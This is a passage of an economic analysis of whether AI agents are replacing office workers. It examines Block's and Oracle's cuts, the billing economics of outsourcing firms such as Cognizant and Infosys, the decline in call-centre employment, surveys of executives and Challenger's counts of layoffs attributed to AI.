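Before the cut, Block had real evidence of AI productivity gains in engineering but little elsewhere. Developers who are 40% faster can produce the same output with 29% fewer people, since 1 / 1.4 is about 0.71. Block cut more than 40% of its staff, so keeping output the same would have required a gain of at least 67% in every department. The 2.5-fold figure would be more than enough, but it dates from April and covers only engineers. Block therefore passes the test for only part of the cut. Oracle has only the unconfirmed story of the 47 administrators and its general sentence about AI. To pass,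 a company would publish the number of cases or contracts its AI agents had completed in each department before the layoffs, and the number that employees had to redo.

Token spending should rise when agents replace people, because the agents use tokens to do the work. In its shareholder letter, Block attributed lower development spending to lower staff costs, "partially offset by higher software and cloud costs". This is the expected direction, but Block gave no amount, and ordinary software can also raise those costs. A rise alone wouldn't be strong evidence of replacement, since Uber's token bill rose sharply while it was still paying all its engineers. For Oracle, the relevant figure is the computing that its own agents use. Outsiders can't separate that from its $55.7 billion in capital spending, and most of the new capacity is for customers.

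Refilled posts are the easiest sign to spot that AI agents failed to replace staff, because companies have to advertise. If a firm dismisses support staff and six months later is recruiting replacements, or paying an outsourcing company to supply them, the agents didn't do the job. Banking Dive reports that after its cut, Block planned to hire senior AI engineers and spend more on sales and marketing. It also enlarged its field sales team. Those are mostly new posts in other kinds of work. Block cut customer operations again in November, so it had apparently not reversed its decision there.

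Oracle's headcount fell by 21,000 even after counting new hires, so it can't have refilled most of the posts. Refilling them could have disproved a claim that AI displaced the workers. But companies also leave posts empty when they close a product line, give the remaining staff more work or shed people after an acquisition. The empty posts prove displacement only if the work is still getting done, so testing the claim means finding out whether hospitals and Oracle's other software customers still get the same support from fewer people.

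## Outsourcing firms: labour that is resold by the hour

Block and Oracle cut their own employees. When a company buys office work from a supplier, as Klarna does with customer service, the loss of work falls on the supplier's staff. The main suppliers are call-centre operators and IT services companies, which build and maintain software for other firms. They make money by selling their employees' time for more than it costs them.

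### The billing rate, the wage and the bench

A supplier's profit on an employee depends on the billing rate (the price a client pays per hour), the employee's cost and utilisation (the share of paid hours that the supplier can bill to a client). Staff who are "on the bench", or between assignments, draw a salary while no client pays for their time.

The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in $40 billion, or about $21,000 per employee. In a hypothetical example with similar revenue per employee, a supplier pays for 2,000 hours of an employee's time a year at a total cost of $15,000 and bills $12.50 an hour. At 85% utilisation, the employee brings in $21,250. Overheads such as sales and head office take a tenth of that, $2,125, which leaves a margin of $4,125.

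| | 85% utilisation | 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours billed | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| Revenue | $21,250 | $17,500 |
| Cost of the employee | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Gross profit | $6,250 | $2,500 |
| Overheads | $2,125 | $2,125 |
| Profit | $4,125 | $375 |

In the second column, the supplier bills 18% fewer hours and loses 91% of its profit because it still pays the whole salary. Below 60% utilisation, the revenue doesn't cover the employee's cost.

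These proportions are close to those of Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies, which reported a gross margin of 30.8% and an operating margin of about 21% in 2025. Infosys described utilisation of 85%, excluding trainees, as "within our comfort range". Trainees earn a salary before any client pays for them. Including them, utilisation was 82.2% in Infosys' *Fact Sheet* for September 2025 and 80.0% in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) for the following quarter. In the example, each percentage point of utilisation is worth $250 a year per employee.

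An outsourcing supplier sells hours of service, so when one client no longer needs a person, it can bill that person's time to another. A bank or an insurer usually can't do this with its own staff. This works only while other clients want more hours. If AI agents reduce what most clients need at the same time, more of the supplier's employees will have no billable work.

### Why agents reach suppliers early

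A client can shrink a contract without dismissing anyone. The firm with ten one-person branch offices in the earlier example saved no payroll when an agent took over 30% of the work. If ten people at a supplier did that work, the client could buy 30% fewer hours, unless the contract set a minimum. At the rates above and 85% utilisation, the client would save $63,750 a year before the cost of the agent. The supplier would lose that revenue and keep paying $45,000 for the equivalent of three people until it found other clients for them or dismissed them.

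The supplier also pays any severance, often in another country. Cognizant, an IT services company based in New Jersey, had 357,600 employees in March 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Cognizant To Cut 4,000 Jobs, Launches 'Project Leap' Amid AI Shift* (2026). Of these, 256,900 worked in India and 41,600 in North America. If an American bank cancels work that a team in India was doing, US job figures may not change.

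Outsourced work is also probably easier to give to an AI agent than most office work, because the client has already had to describe it precisely enough for a contract and usually counts the cases and checks their quality.

The low price of outsourced labour, however, weakens the case for replacing it. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2–10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent. Pennies may cover the tokens, but a client that buys a finished product pays more. Salesforce, for example, charges $2 per resolution. Ten minutes of the Philippine employee's time costs a client about $2.08, so the agent saves almost nothing, whereas ten minutes of the average American office worker's time costs about $6.07. Ready-made agents should therefore replace call staff in rich countries before those in the Philippines, unless the client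 is big enough to build its own agent cheaply, as Klarna was.

### Who gains when an agent does the work

Suppliers bill either by the hour or by the result, such as a fixed price for a finished project or for each claim processed. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. The client pays $12,500, and the supplier makes about $3,680 after staff costs, including the usual paid time between assignments. An AI agent then cuts the job to 600 hours and uses $1,000 of tokens.

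| Contract | Client's total cost | Supplier's profit on the job if freed staff work for other clients | Supplier's profit if freed staff stay on the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, client buys the tokens | $8,500 | $2,210 | −$1,320 |
| Fixed price, supplier buys the tokens | $12,500 | $6,210 | $2,680 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets the gain from using the agent, so the supplier has a reason to adopt it slowly. The supplier gets the gain under a fixed price, but only if it finds other work for the freed staff or stops paying them. If they remain idle on its payroll, it earns $1,000 less than it did without the agent.

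The client will eventually ask for a lower price. If the freed staff have other work, any price between about $9,970 and $12,500 leaves both sides better off than before, so the renewal price might be in that range. It could be lower if a competitor with the same agent bids. A supplier that charges by the result also pays for the agent's failed attempts, as Salesforce does with Help Agent.

Cognizant has been moving towards such contracts. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that fixed-price and transaction-based work made up nearly 58% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, over five percentage points more than four years earlier. For hourly work, the company's price lists make the client responsible for the AI's share and Cognizant for the human share, according to CRN's *Cognizant Sets Aside $270 Million For Layoffs In ‘Project Leap’* (2026). Cognizant's chief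 executive, Ravi Kumar S, said some clients then ask the company to manage both.

Gandharv also describes a job where seven Cognizant employees used Devin, a coding agent, to convert old software for the shipping company Odyssey Logistics. Each person delivered about a third more, and Odyssey's net costs were 37% lower than with the conventional approach. A third more output per person cuts labour per unit by only 25%, so some of the saving must have come from elsewhere, perhaps cheaper staff or a lower price. The figures are Cognizant's own, but they suggest the client got a good part of the gain.

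### Call-centre jobs since 2023

The broadest evidence on call centres comes from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. It found that global headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. Before that, there had been no year-on-year fall in any quarter from 2009 onward.

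The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount rose and fell with other office and administrative work until the launch of ChatGPT. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause. Causes particular to call centres, such as overhiring during the pandemic or customers preferring apps to phone calls, could still explain the decline. Revelio also builds its data largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers probably don't keep up to date.

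A fall of 5.3% over about two and a half years is small for an industry with high turnover. Manila Bulletin's *PH contact center firms continue to post slowing attrition rates* reports that 45% of Philippine call-centre staff left in 2022, a figure that includes dismissals. At even half that rate, a company could shrink by 5.3% in about three months by not replacing people who leave. Most of the decline could therefore have happened without layoffs.

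Revelio also tracked where people went after call-centre jobs in middle-income countries. Of those who changed jobs, 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures combine people who would have left anyway with any whom AI agents displaced, but they suggest that the growing, better-paid office jobs in the same countries are hard to reach from a call centre.

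TP, formerly Teleperformance, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. The chief executive of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%. If TaskUs bills by the hour, much of that saving would be lost revenue for the company.

Employment is still growing in the Philippines, where the industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business process management in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. This count is broader than Revelio's because it includes back-office work such as claims processing. If the two counts are roughly comparable, call centres elsewhere must have lost well over 60,000 workers, because the global total fell that year. In the article, the economist J.C. Punongbayan warns that the increase doesn't rule out displacement, because the industry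 might have hired more people without AI.

### Headcount at Cognizant and Infosys

Cognizant announced a restructuring called Project Leap in April 2026. The company described its aim as higher productivity "through AI-led efficiencies" (*Form 10-Q*, 2026), and in its first-quarter results also described it as a way to fund investments in AI and retraining (Cognizant, 2026). By the company's own description, Leap combines automation with payroll cuts that pay for AI, and its accounts don't separate the two.

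Cognizant budgeted $200–270 million for severance and related costs but did not say how many people it would dismiss. Press estimates range from 4,000 to 15,000, a figure CRN attributes to the Indian news site Moneycontrol. Das (2026), in *Cognizant plans AI-led restructuring, to spend up to $320 million*, gives an industry rule of thumb of $100 million for every 10,000 employees, which would mean 20,000 to 27,000 people. At 4,000, the budget comes to at least $50,000 each, a lot for a mostly Indian workforce, so the true number is probably higher unless Cognizant cut many jobs in North America.

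The company planned to hire more than 20,000 graduates in the same year, according to Business Today's *Cognizant to cut over 4000 jobs* (2026). Kumar said he wanted a broader base of junior staff and fewer levels above them. Replacing an experienced employee with a graduate lowers the average wage even if agents do none of the work, so part of Leap's savings may not come from automation.

Cognizant (2026) reported 356,700 employees on June 30, 2026, about 12,900 more than a year earlier, based on Cognizant (2025). Acquisitions account for some of the increase, since Cognizant spent $1.3 billion on them in the first half of 2026. The headcount was only 900 lower than in March, but Kumar had said the cuts would take a couple of months and their effects several more.

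By the end of September 2026, over half of Cognizant's software development was AI-assisted, Gandharv reports, but revenue per employee, excluding trainees, had risen only a little over 3%. AI may have saved more work than this figure suggests, because if agents cut the hours in a project by a fifth and the client's price also falls by a fifth, revenue per employee stays the same. The adjusted operating margin rose by 0.3 points to 16.3%, its highest in four years (Yang, 2026, *Cognizant Earnings*), so the company seems to be keeping some of the gain from AI or from its other savings.

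Infosys had 332,542 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), citing the company's fact sheet. That is 4,480 more than in June but only 551 more than a year earlier. Quarterly revenue was $5,145 million, up 1.5% from a year earlier, according to the company release in Milwaukee Sun's *Infosys* (2026).

Infosys also reports that AI projects for clients rose from 8.2% to 10.5% of its revenue in one quarter (Gandharv, 2026, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*). Total revenue grew by 1.2% over the same three months, so revenue from everything else must have shrunk by about 1.3%. Some of this shift may be relabelling, because a supplier can call an ordinary software project an AI project once its engineers use agents. But if the shift is real, new AI work is replacing older work at Infosys without adding much to total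 revenue. The company also cut its revenue growth forecast for the year from 1.5–3% to 1–2% (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*).

Other Indian suppliers are growing slowly as well. TCS, the largest, had 598,056 employees at the end of September, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026) reports that it added 4,258 in the quarter, its third increase in a row. India's top five IT companies together added 16,055 employees over six months, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026), which is small compared with the 930,000 people employed by TCS and Infosys alone.

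### Why some suppliers are still growing

Relocation is a good explanation for the Philippine figures. An American company that moves a job there replaces a loaded cost of about $65,600 with a bill of about $21,000, without using an agent. AI may encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that better handling of language lets companies "trade labor more easily across countries". The article cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. But relocation would leave the global number of jobs roughly unchanged, so it can't explain why Revelio's total is falling.

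It could also reverse for political reasons. A bipartisan bill in Congress and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission would discourage American companies from sending calls abroad. Punongbayan thinks clients may already be postponing expansion in the Philippines because of them. Such a delay would look much like automation in the job figures.

Demand may also have risen because AI made service cheaper. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which support staff with AI assistance resolved 15% more issues per hour, with less experienced staff gaining most. If every Philippine supplier had achieved that gain within 2025, the volume of work would have had to grow by about 19% to produce the reported 3.7% growth in employment. Such a large rise in one year is unlikely, so most suppliers had probably achieved only part of the gain.

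The remaining explanation is delay, and there is some direct evidence for it. DMG Consulting's *Will AI help or hurt contact center BPOs* argues that most companies are not achieving the staff cuts they expected from AI. Some that dismissed call staff are quietly replacing them, often through outsourcing firms, which can supply people quickly. A client's failed attempt at automation can therefore add to a supplier's headcount. The LessWrong essay blamed the slow pace on technology that wasn't ready and on customers who prefer to talk to people. The point about technology is weaker now, since Salesforce reports that its agents resolve 70% of inquiries. Contracts can also delay cuts, because many run for several years and a client may have to wait for renewal to buy fewer hours.

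If delay is the main reason, the losses should grow as contracts expire, and the steepening fall in Revelio's data is consistent with that. The Philippine industry is planning for slower growth, not a decline. Its association has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan regards the change as partly a correction of an overambitious plan, because the old target required growth of about 9.6% a year and the new one requires about 4%, close to the 2025 rate.

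## What executives report about headcount

Most of the companies described so far made the news because their cuts were large. Surveys of executives also cover thousands of firms that did not make the news. In the largest international survey, about nine in ten executives said AI had not changed the number of people they employ. In a Gartner survey, about 80% said their company had cut staff. Most of the difference comes from which firms took part and what they were asked.

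### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The respondents, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, belonged to survey panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. Paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, so these panels pay nothing, and the organisers of the US and UK panels phone recruits to confirm their positions.

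Each executive said how adopting AI had affected the number of employees in the business over the past three years. They could choose no effect, a rise or fall of up to 5%, or a rise or fall of more than 5%. They then answered the same question about the next three years.

| Country | No effect so far | Average effect, past three years | Expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
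| UK | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | A smaller fall |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | Balanced: 16% expect cuts, 16% expect increases |
| All four | Over 90% | About zero | −0.7% |

Looking ahead, 26% of firms expected AI to reduce their headcount (18% by a small amount and 8% by a large one), 63% expected no effect, and the remaining 11% or so expected to employ more people. The average expected change of −0.7% would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries by 2028.

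Yotzov and colleagues calculated the averages by counting every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. The 8% of firms expecting large cuts therefore contribute 0.6 percentage points to the expected fall, and the 18% expecting small cuts contribute 0.45. If the large cuts averaged 15% instead, the overall forecast would be about −1.3%. The forecast depends heavily on how much a small group of firms will cut, which the survey didn't measure.

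The forecast also covers more than office work. The survey's definition of AI included robots and self-driving vehicles, and the British firms that expected the largest falls were in wholesale and retail (−2.0%) and in accommodation and food (−1.8%).

A smaller group of British executives who expected cuts also said how they would make them. About two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. This fits Oi's theory of hiring costs.

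About 3,000 US employees answered the same questions in December 2025. They expected AI to increase employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a 1.2% fall. The executives' answers probably deserve more weight, because executives see hiring plans that employees usually don't and will make many of the decisions they are forecasting. Employees may also be hopeful about their own jobs.

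### Later waves

Executives' expectations have become somewhat more negative. In early 2025, British firms expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected a 1.4% reduction. According to a summary of the paper's October 2026 revision in the newsletter *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (Orrell, 2026), executives still reported almost no net effect on jobs over the past three years, but more than 40% of firms now expected either gains or losses, up from 37%.

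In the US team's March 2026 survey, firms reported spending an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, including hardware, training and IT support (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*). More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, so a few heavy spenders account for most of the average.

A firm that spends $2,068 per employee on AI would have to cut about 3.2% of its staff to cover the bill from payroll, assuming each employee costs $65,600 a year, the minimum loaded cost of an average office worker. US executives expected headcount to fall by only 1.2% over three years, so on average they were not planning to pay for AI with salaries alone and must have been counting on higher sales or other savings. If a firm spent $200 per employee, a 0.3% cut would be enough.

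Firms also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next twelve months, by 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without. In professional and business services, the expected reduction for workers without degrees was 1.8%. If these are percentages of hires, the effect on headcount is much smaller. A firm that replaces a fifth of its staff each year and hires 1% fewer people ends the year with 0.2% fewer employees. Barrero and colleagues think their estimates are too pessimistic for the economy as a whole, because they leave out jobs at new firms and the extra demand that higher productivity would create.

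### Which firms and which jobs

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed finance chiefs for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and these executives gave more detail about the kinds of work affected. Between November 11 and December 16, 2025, the researchers collected 603 responses from a panel run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks. They collected 145 more from other finance executives by mid-January. The median firm had 118 employees.

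The finance chiefs reported essentially no effect of AI on employment in 2025. For 2026, after weighting the answers to represent the whole economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimated a fall of about 0.4%:

| Sector | Expected effect of AI on employment, 2026 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | −1.2% | −111,000 |
| High-skill services, such as health care and professional services | −0.5% | −272,000 |
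| Manufacturing and construction | −0.3% | −58,000 |
| Low-skill services, such as retail and transport | −0.1% | −62,000 |
| All | −0.4% | −502,000 |

The 95% confidence interval for the total is 78,000 to 925,000 jobs, so the survey shows little beyond the fact that finance chiefs expected some losses. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected slight growth. Among firms that did not invest in AI, size made no difference.

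Finance chiefs also described in their own words which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. Baslandze and colleagues divided the mentions of replacement by the mentions of enhancement for each group of occupations:

| Occupation group | Replacement mentions per enhancement mention |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.0 |
| Business and financial, such as accountants | 0.8 |
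| Computer and IT | 0.6 |
| Legal | 0.5 |
| Management | 0.1 |

The ratios are based on mentions rather than jobs, and all the mentions came from managers, which may be partly why management looks so safe. The staffing forecasts are more concrete. Finance chiefs expected the share of employees in routine clerical work to fall by 2.2 percentage points by 2028. Clerical staff made up 19% of the average firm's employees, so if total headcount stayed the same, roughly one clerical job in nine would disappear. Skilled technical jobs would replace more than half of these.

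In a follow-up in the first quarter of 2026, about half of the finance chiefs expected AI to cause no job losses at their company in 2026 or in 2028. Those who expected losses in 2026 expected slightly larger ones in 2028.

The US Census Bureau has asked a much larger sample of businesses whether AI changed their total employment in the last six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. Far more firms used AI by the later survey, but the share reporting an effect on employment had not grown.

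Regional Federal Reserve surveys also suggest limited effects on headcount. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) bases its conclusion on firms in New York and northern New Jersey. In the St. Louis Fed's district, nearly half of businesses surveyed in May 2026 expected AI to have no noticeable effect on staffing over the next year (TechInformed, *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*).

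### Gartner's 80%

Gartner surveyed 350 executives around the world in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. Gartner (2026) reported that about 80% of these companies had reduced their workforce. The rate was nearly the same at companies reporting higher returns from the technology as at those reporting modest or negative ones.

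Gartner's announcement calls these "AI layoffs" but doesn't include the question's wording or the size of the cuts. In most years, many companies with billions in revenue reduce staff somewhere, and Gartner published no figure for similar companies without automation. The 80% figure therefore can't show how many firms cut jobs because of AI.

The cuts were probably small. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst behind the study, described them as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts" (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). If 80% of large firms each cut about 0.9% of their staff because of AI, the average cut would be 0.7%, the figure finance chiefs at large firms expected for 2026. Gartner's companies are much larger than most of those firms, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the two surveys needn't conflict.

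The lack of a link between job cuts and returns is limited evidence that the two are unrelated. If the 350 companies split evenly into high and low returns, chance could produce a difference of about eight percentage points between the groups in the share that cut jobs, so a real difference of that size could go unnoticed. The yes-or-no question also groups a company that cut 20 jobs with one that cut 4,000, and executives estimated the returns themselves.

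Finance chiefs whose firms invested in AI mainly to reduce labor costs did not report reliably higher productivity gains, whereas those whose firms wanted better products or more customers did.

In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports that layoffs tied to AI announcements had a measurable link to productivity, but managers' optimism about AI did not. This doesn't contradict Gartner, because if productivity means sales per employee, it rises when a firm has fewer employees, as it did at Klarna, whether or not the AI spending paid off.

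### One firm, three answers

Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees starts using an agent to process invoices. It dismisses 60 clerks and hires 40 engineers, so its headcount falls by 20, or 0.2%. In Gartner's survey, it would count as having reduced its workforce. Its finance chief would tell Baslandze and colleagues that AI had replaced clerical roles but tick "little to no change" for total employment, because the next option starts at a 1% fall. In the four-country survey, the chief executive would probably choose "no impact".

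When asked which roles AI would replace, 44% of chief financial officers named at least one. Those who did expected AI to reduce their firms' total employment by only 0.55% in 2026, and the others expected a rise of 0.22%.

The results also depend on which firms were studied. Gartner interviewed only very large companies that were already using automation, whereas 31% of the firms Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used no AI. Large firms employ more people in narrow, repetitive jobs, so an AI agent is more likely to make whole positions unnecessary there.

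Survey respondents are also more likely to predict AI-related layoffs than a fall in headcount. *CEOs planning job cuts* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Mercer of 825 top executives and 1,650 human resources leaders in sixteen countries, the vast majority of whom expected AI-driven layoffs at their companies within two years. In the four-country survey, only 26% expected any AI-related fall in headcount over three years. Both groups may be right, since a company can lay people off and hire others, though Mercer's respondents were also thinking about a single dramatic event that has been in the news constantly.

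### Forecasts, opinions and sponsors

These surveys contain three kinds of answer. Some executives recall what happened, which payroll data can partly check. Some forecast what they will do, though their plans may change. Other answers are opinions. For example, Great Place to Work, a firm that certifies employers, asked nearly 4,000 workers in 25 countries about the AI tools their company provides.

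| Survey | Kind of answer | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Recollection and three-year forecast | Nothing to the firms; central banks and universities run it |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Recollection of 2025, forecasts to 2028 | Nothing to the firms; two Federal Reserve Banks and Duke University run it |
| Census Bureau | Recollection of six months | Nothing; it is a government agency |
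| Gartner | Recollection | Research, advice and conferences for executives |
| Mercer | Two-year forecast | Human resources consulting |
| Great Place to Work | Opinion | Certification of employers and staff surveys |

Gartner has a commercial interest in the conclusions of its survey, though its counts may still be correct. It recommends that companies spend more on skills, roles and operating models, and directs clients to its report on the subject. The survey found that job cuts were equally common among companies with good and bad returns, which doesn't prove that the recommended spending improves returns. Gartner's claim that autonomous business will create more jobs than it destroys by 2028 or 2029 is a forecast by its analysts, not a survey result.

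### Regret and rehiring

The published results of these surveys don't show how many firms regretted their cuts or refilled the jobs. Those figures would help a manager decide whether to dismiss people now or wait. In the earlier calculation for Block, cutting first made sense unless about a third or more of the dismissals were mistakes.

Reversals and regret would be hard to measure. The Commonwealth Bank had to reverse its job cuts in public, but most firms don't. A company that replaces dismissed staff through an outsourcing firm, as DMG Consulting says some do, could truthfully report that its headcount had fallen and stayed down. Regret is also ambiguous, because an executive may regret the bad publicity, or the choice of whom to dismiss, and still believe that the jobs were unnecessary.

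### What executives can and cannot know

Executives know how many people they employ, which positions they closed and what they budgeted. If an AI agent took over invoice processing and the firm then closed its invoice department, they have a good idea why. They are also more likely to be candid in a survey that doesn't name their company than in a press release, because investors won't see their answers.

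To report how AI changed headcount, executives have to estimate how many people their firm would employ without AI, which they can't observe. A company whose headcount grew 3% in a good year might have grown 4% without AI. Without an estimate of that one-point difference, its chief executive would probably answer "no effect".

There is some evidence that executives struggle with this kind of question. Finance chiefs said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about AI's effect on revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue may arrive later, since the implied gain was expected to rise to 1.8% in 2026, but optimism among the finance chiefs would produce the same gap.

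Executives may also have little direct contact with the work. Respondents in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. In the Great Place to Work poll, which Angelo also reports, 82% of executives said their company provided AI tools that helped them do their job better, compared with 48% of frontline managers and 38% of staff without managerial duties.

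Many executives have no detailed plan to base a forecast on. Mitchell (2026), in *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact*, reports on a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. Of those surveyed, 11% had fully built AI into their workforce planning, and 35% had done so for some parts of the company. Another 34% were still discussing it, and 13% were not yet assessing it.

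Yotzov and colleagues defend their respondents' forecasts by comparing past predictions of sales and employment with what happened a year later. Predictions and outcomes move together, but the slope in one employment comparison is only 0.47, so firms that predicted employment growth ten points higher than others had growth about five points higher. That comparison also tests one-year forecasts of total employment, which are easier to make than three-year forecasts of how much of the change AI will cause.

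Reduced hiring is probably the easiest effect to miss. A finance chief sees total headcount but may not know that a team leader left a vacancy open because an AI agent was handling the work. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used monthly payroll records from Denmark instead of asking managers. It found that employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% behind trend by late 2025, relative to other firms, because the adopters hired less.

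## What layoff counts and payroll records show

Layoff counts and payroll records are useful outside checks on what executives report. Layoff counts add up the cuts that companies announce, and payroll records show how many people they employ. In 2026 employers blamed AI for cuts equal to less than 1% of ordinary US layoffs. Payroll records show little change in total employment, but a large shortfall among young people in the jobs that AI can most easily do.

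### How Challenger counts job cuts

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by industry, state and reason. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that Challenger records the employer's stated reason and does not independently measure the cause.

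Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts for the year so far totaled 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. That drop has little to do with AI, since more than half of it comes from government, where cuts fell by 92%.

By contrast, job cuts attributed to AI rose. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 (28% of that month's total) and 142,393 in the year so far (21%), up from 54,836 in all of 2025. The 2026 cuts make up about two thirds of the 214,218 attributed to AI since 2023.

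Monthly figures vary widely because a few large announcements dominate them. AI accounted for a record 38,579 cuts in May and only 1,265 in October. The November rebound may be largely the work of one company. Procter & Gamble, the Ohio-based household goods maker, said that month it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio's cuts rose to 15,790, from 1,380 in November 2025, and CFi.CN describes the company's plan as automation. If Challenger listed the company's cuts under AI, they could make up as much as three quarters of the month's AI total. Many of those jobs are probably in factories and warehouses, so the cuts are weak evidence about office work.

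*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Challenger's total to the end of October was about 193,000. The similar totals don't independently confirm each other, because both depend on what companies say when they announce layoffs.

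### A small share of ordinary layoffs

American employers lay off or discharge many people even in good months. The total for July 2026 was 1.7 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Goldman's count of layoffs over three and a half years equals about 12% of that one-month total, or roughly four days of layoffs and discharges at the July rate.

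| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Monthly average | Share of 1.7 million monthly layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman) | 208,000 | 4,950 | 0.3% |
| January to November 2026 (Challenger) | 142,393 | 12,940 | 0.8% |
| May 2026, the highest month | 38,579 | 38,579 | 2.3% |
| October 2026, the lowest month of the year | 1,265 | 1,265 | 0.1% |

These shares are rough, because an announced cut may happen years later. The official figure also includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs ended, so AI's share of office layoffs must be higher than its share of all layoffs.

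Challenger's report covers only about one in every 27 official layoffs, since its 692,510 cuts average about 63,000 a month. Nobody has recorded a reason for the other 26. AI is very unlikely to have caused 21% of those too, which would make it responsible for some 350,000 layoffs a month in all, because total layoffs fell while AI-attributed cuts more than doubled. Monthly layoffs were 1.9 million in October 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 1.567 million a year later, according to Carter (2026), in *Job Market*.

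### What announcements leave out, and what they wrongly include

Goldman's 208,000 excludes attrition and withdrawn vacancies, as Lichtenberg notes, so hardly any of the fall in Klarna's own headcount would count.

Goldman therefore also estimates AI's effect with a model. Its June estimate was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Employers hire about 5.1 million people a month, so 11,000 fewer hires would be a drop of about 0.2%, too small to notice in the national figures. Goldman finds the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI tend to have weaker payroll growth. The link is statistically significant, but these industries may differ in other ways too. Goldman's August research described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in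 Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

Announced cuts can also overstate layoffs. Procter & Gamble has four years to change its plans, and the difference between cutting 20% and cutting 30% is thousands of jobs. Some of the cuts may come from retirements. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its 45 job cuts within weeks, but a count of announcements would have included them.

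The reasons companies give for layoffs are even less reliable than the counts, and "AI washing" is only part of the problem. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. His firm's AI category therefore combines jobs replaced by AI with jobs cut to pay for it. A company that has automated a department may also blame the economy or give no reason.

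### Young workers in exposed jobs

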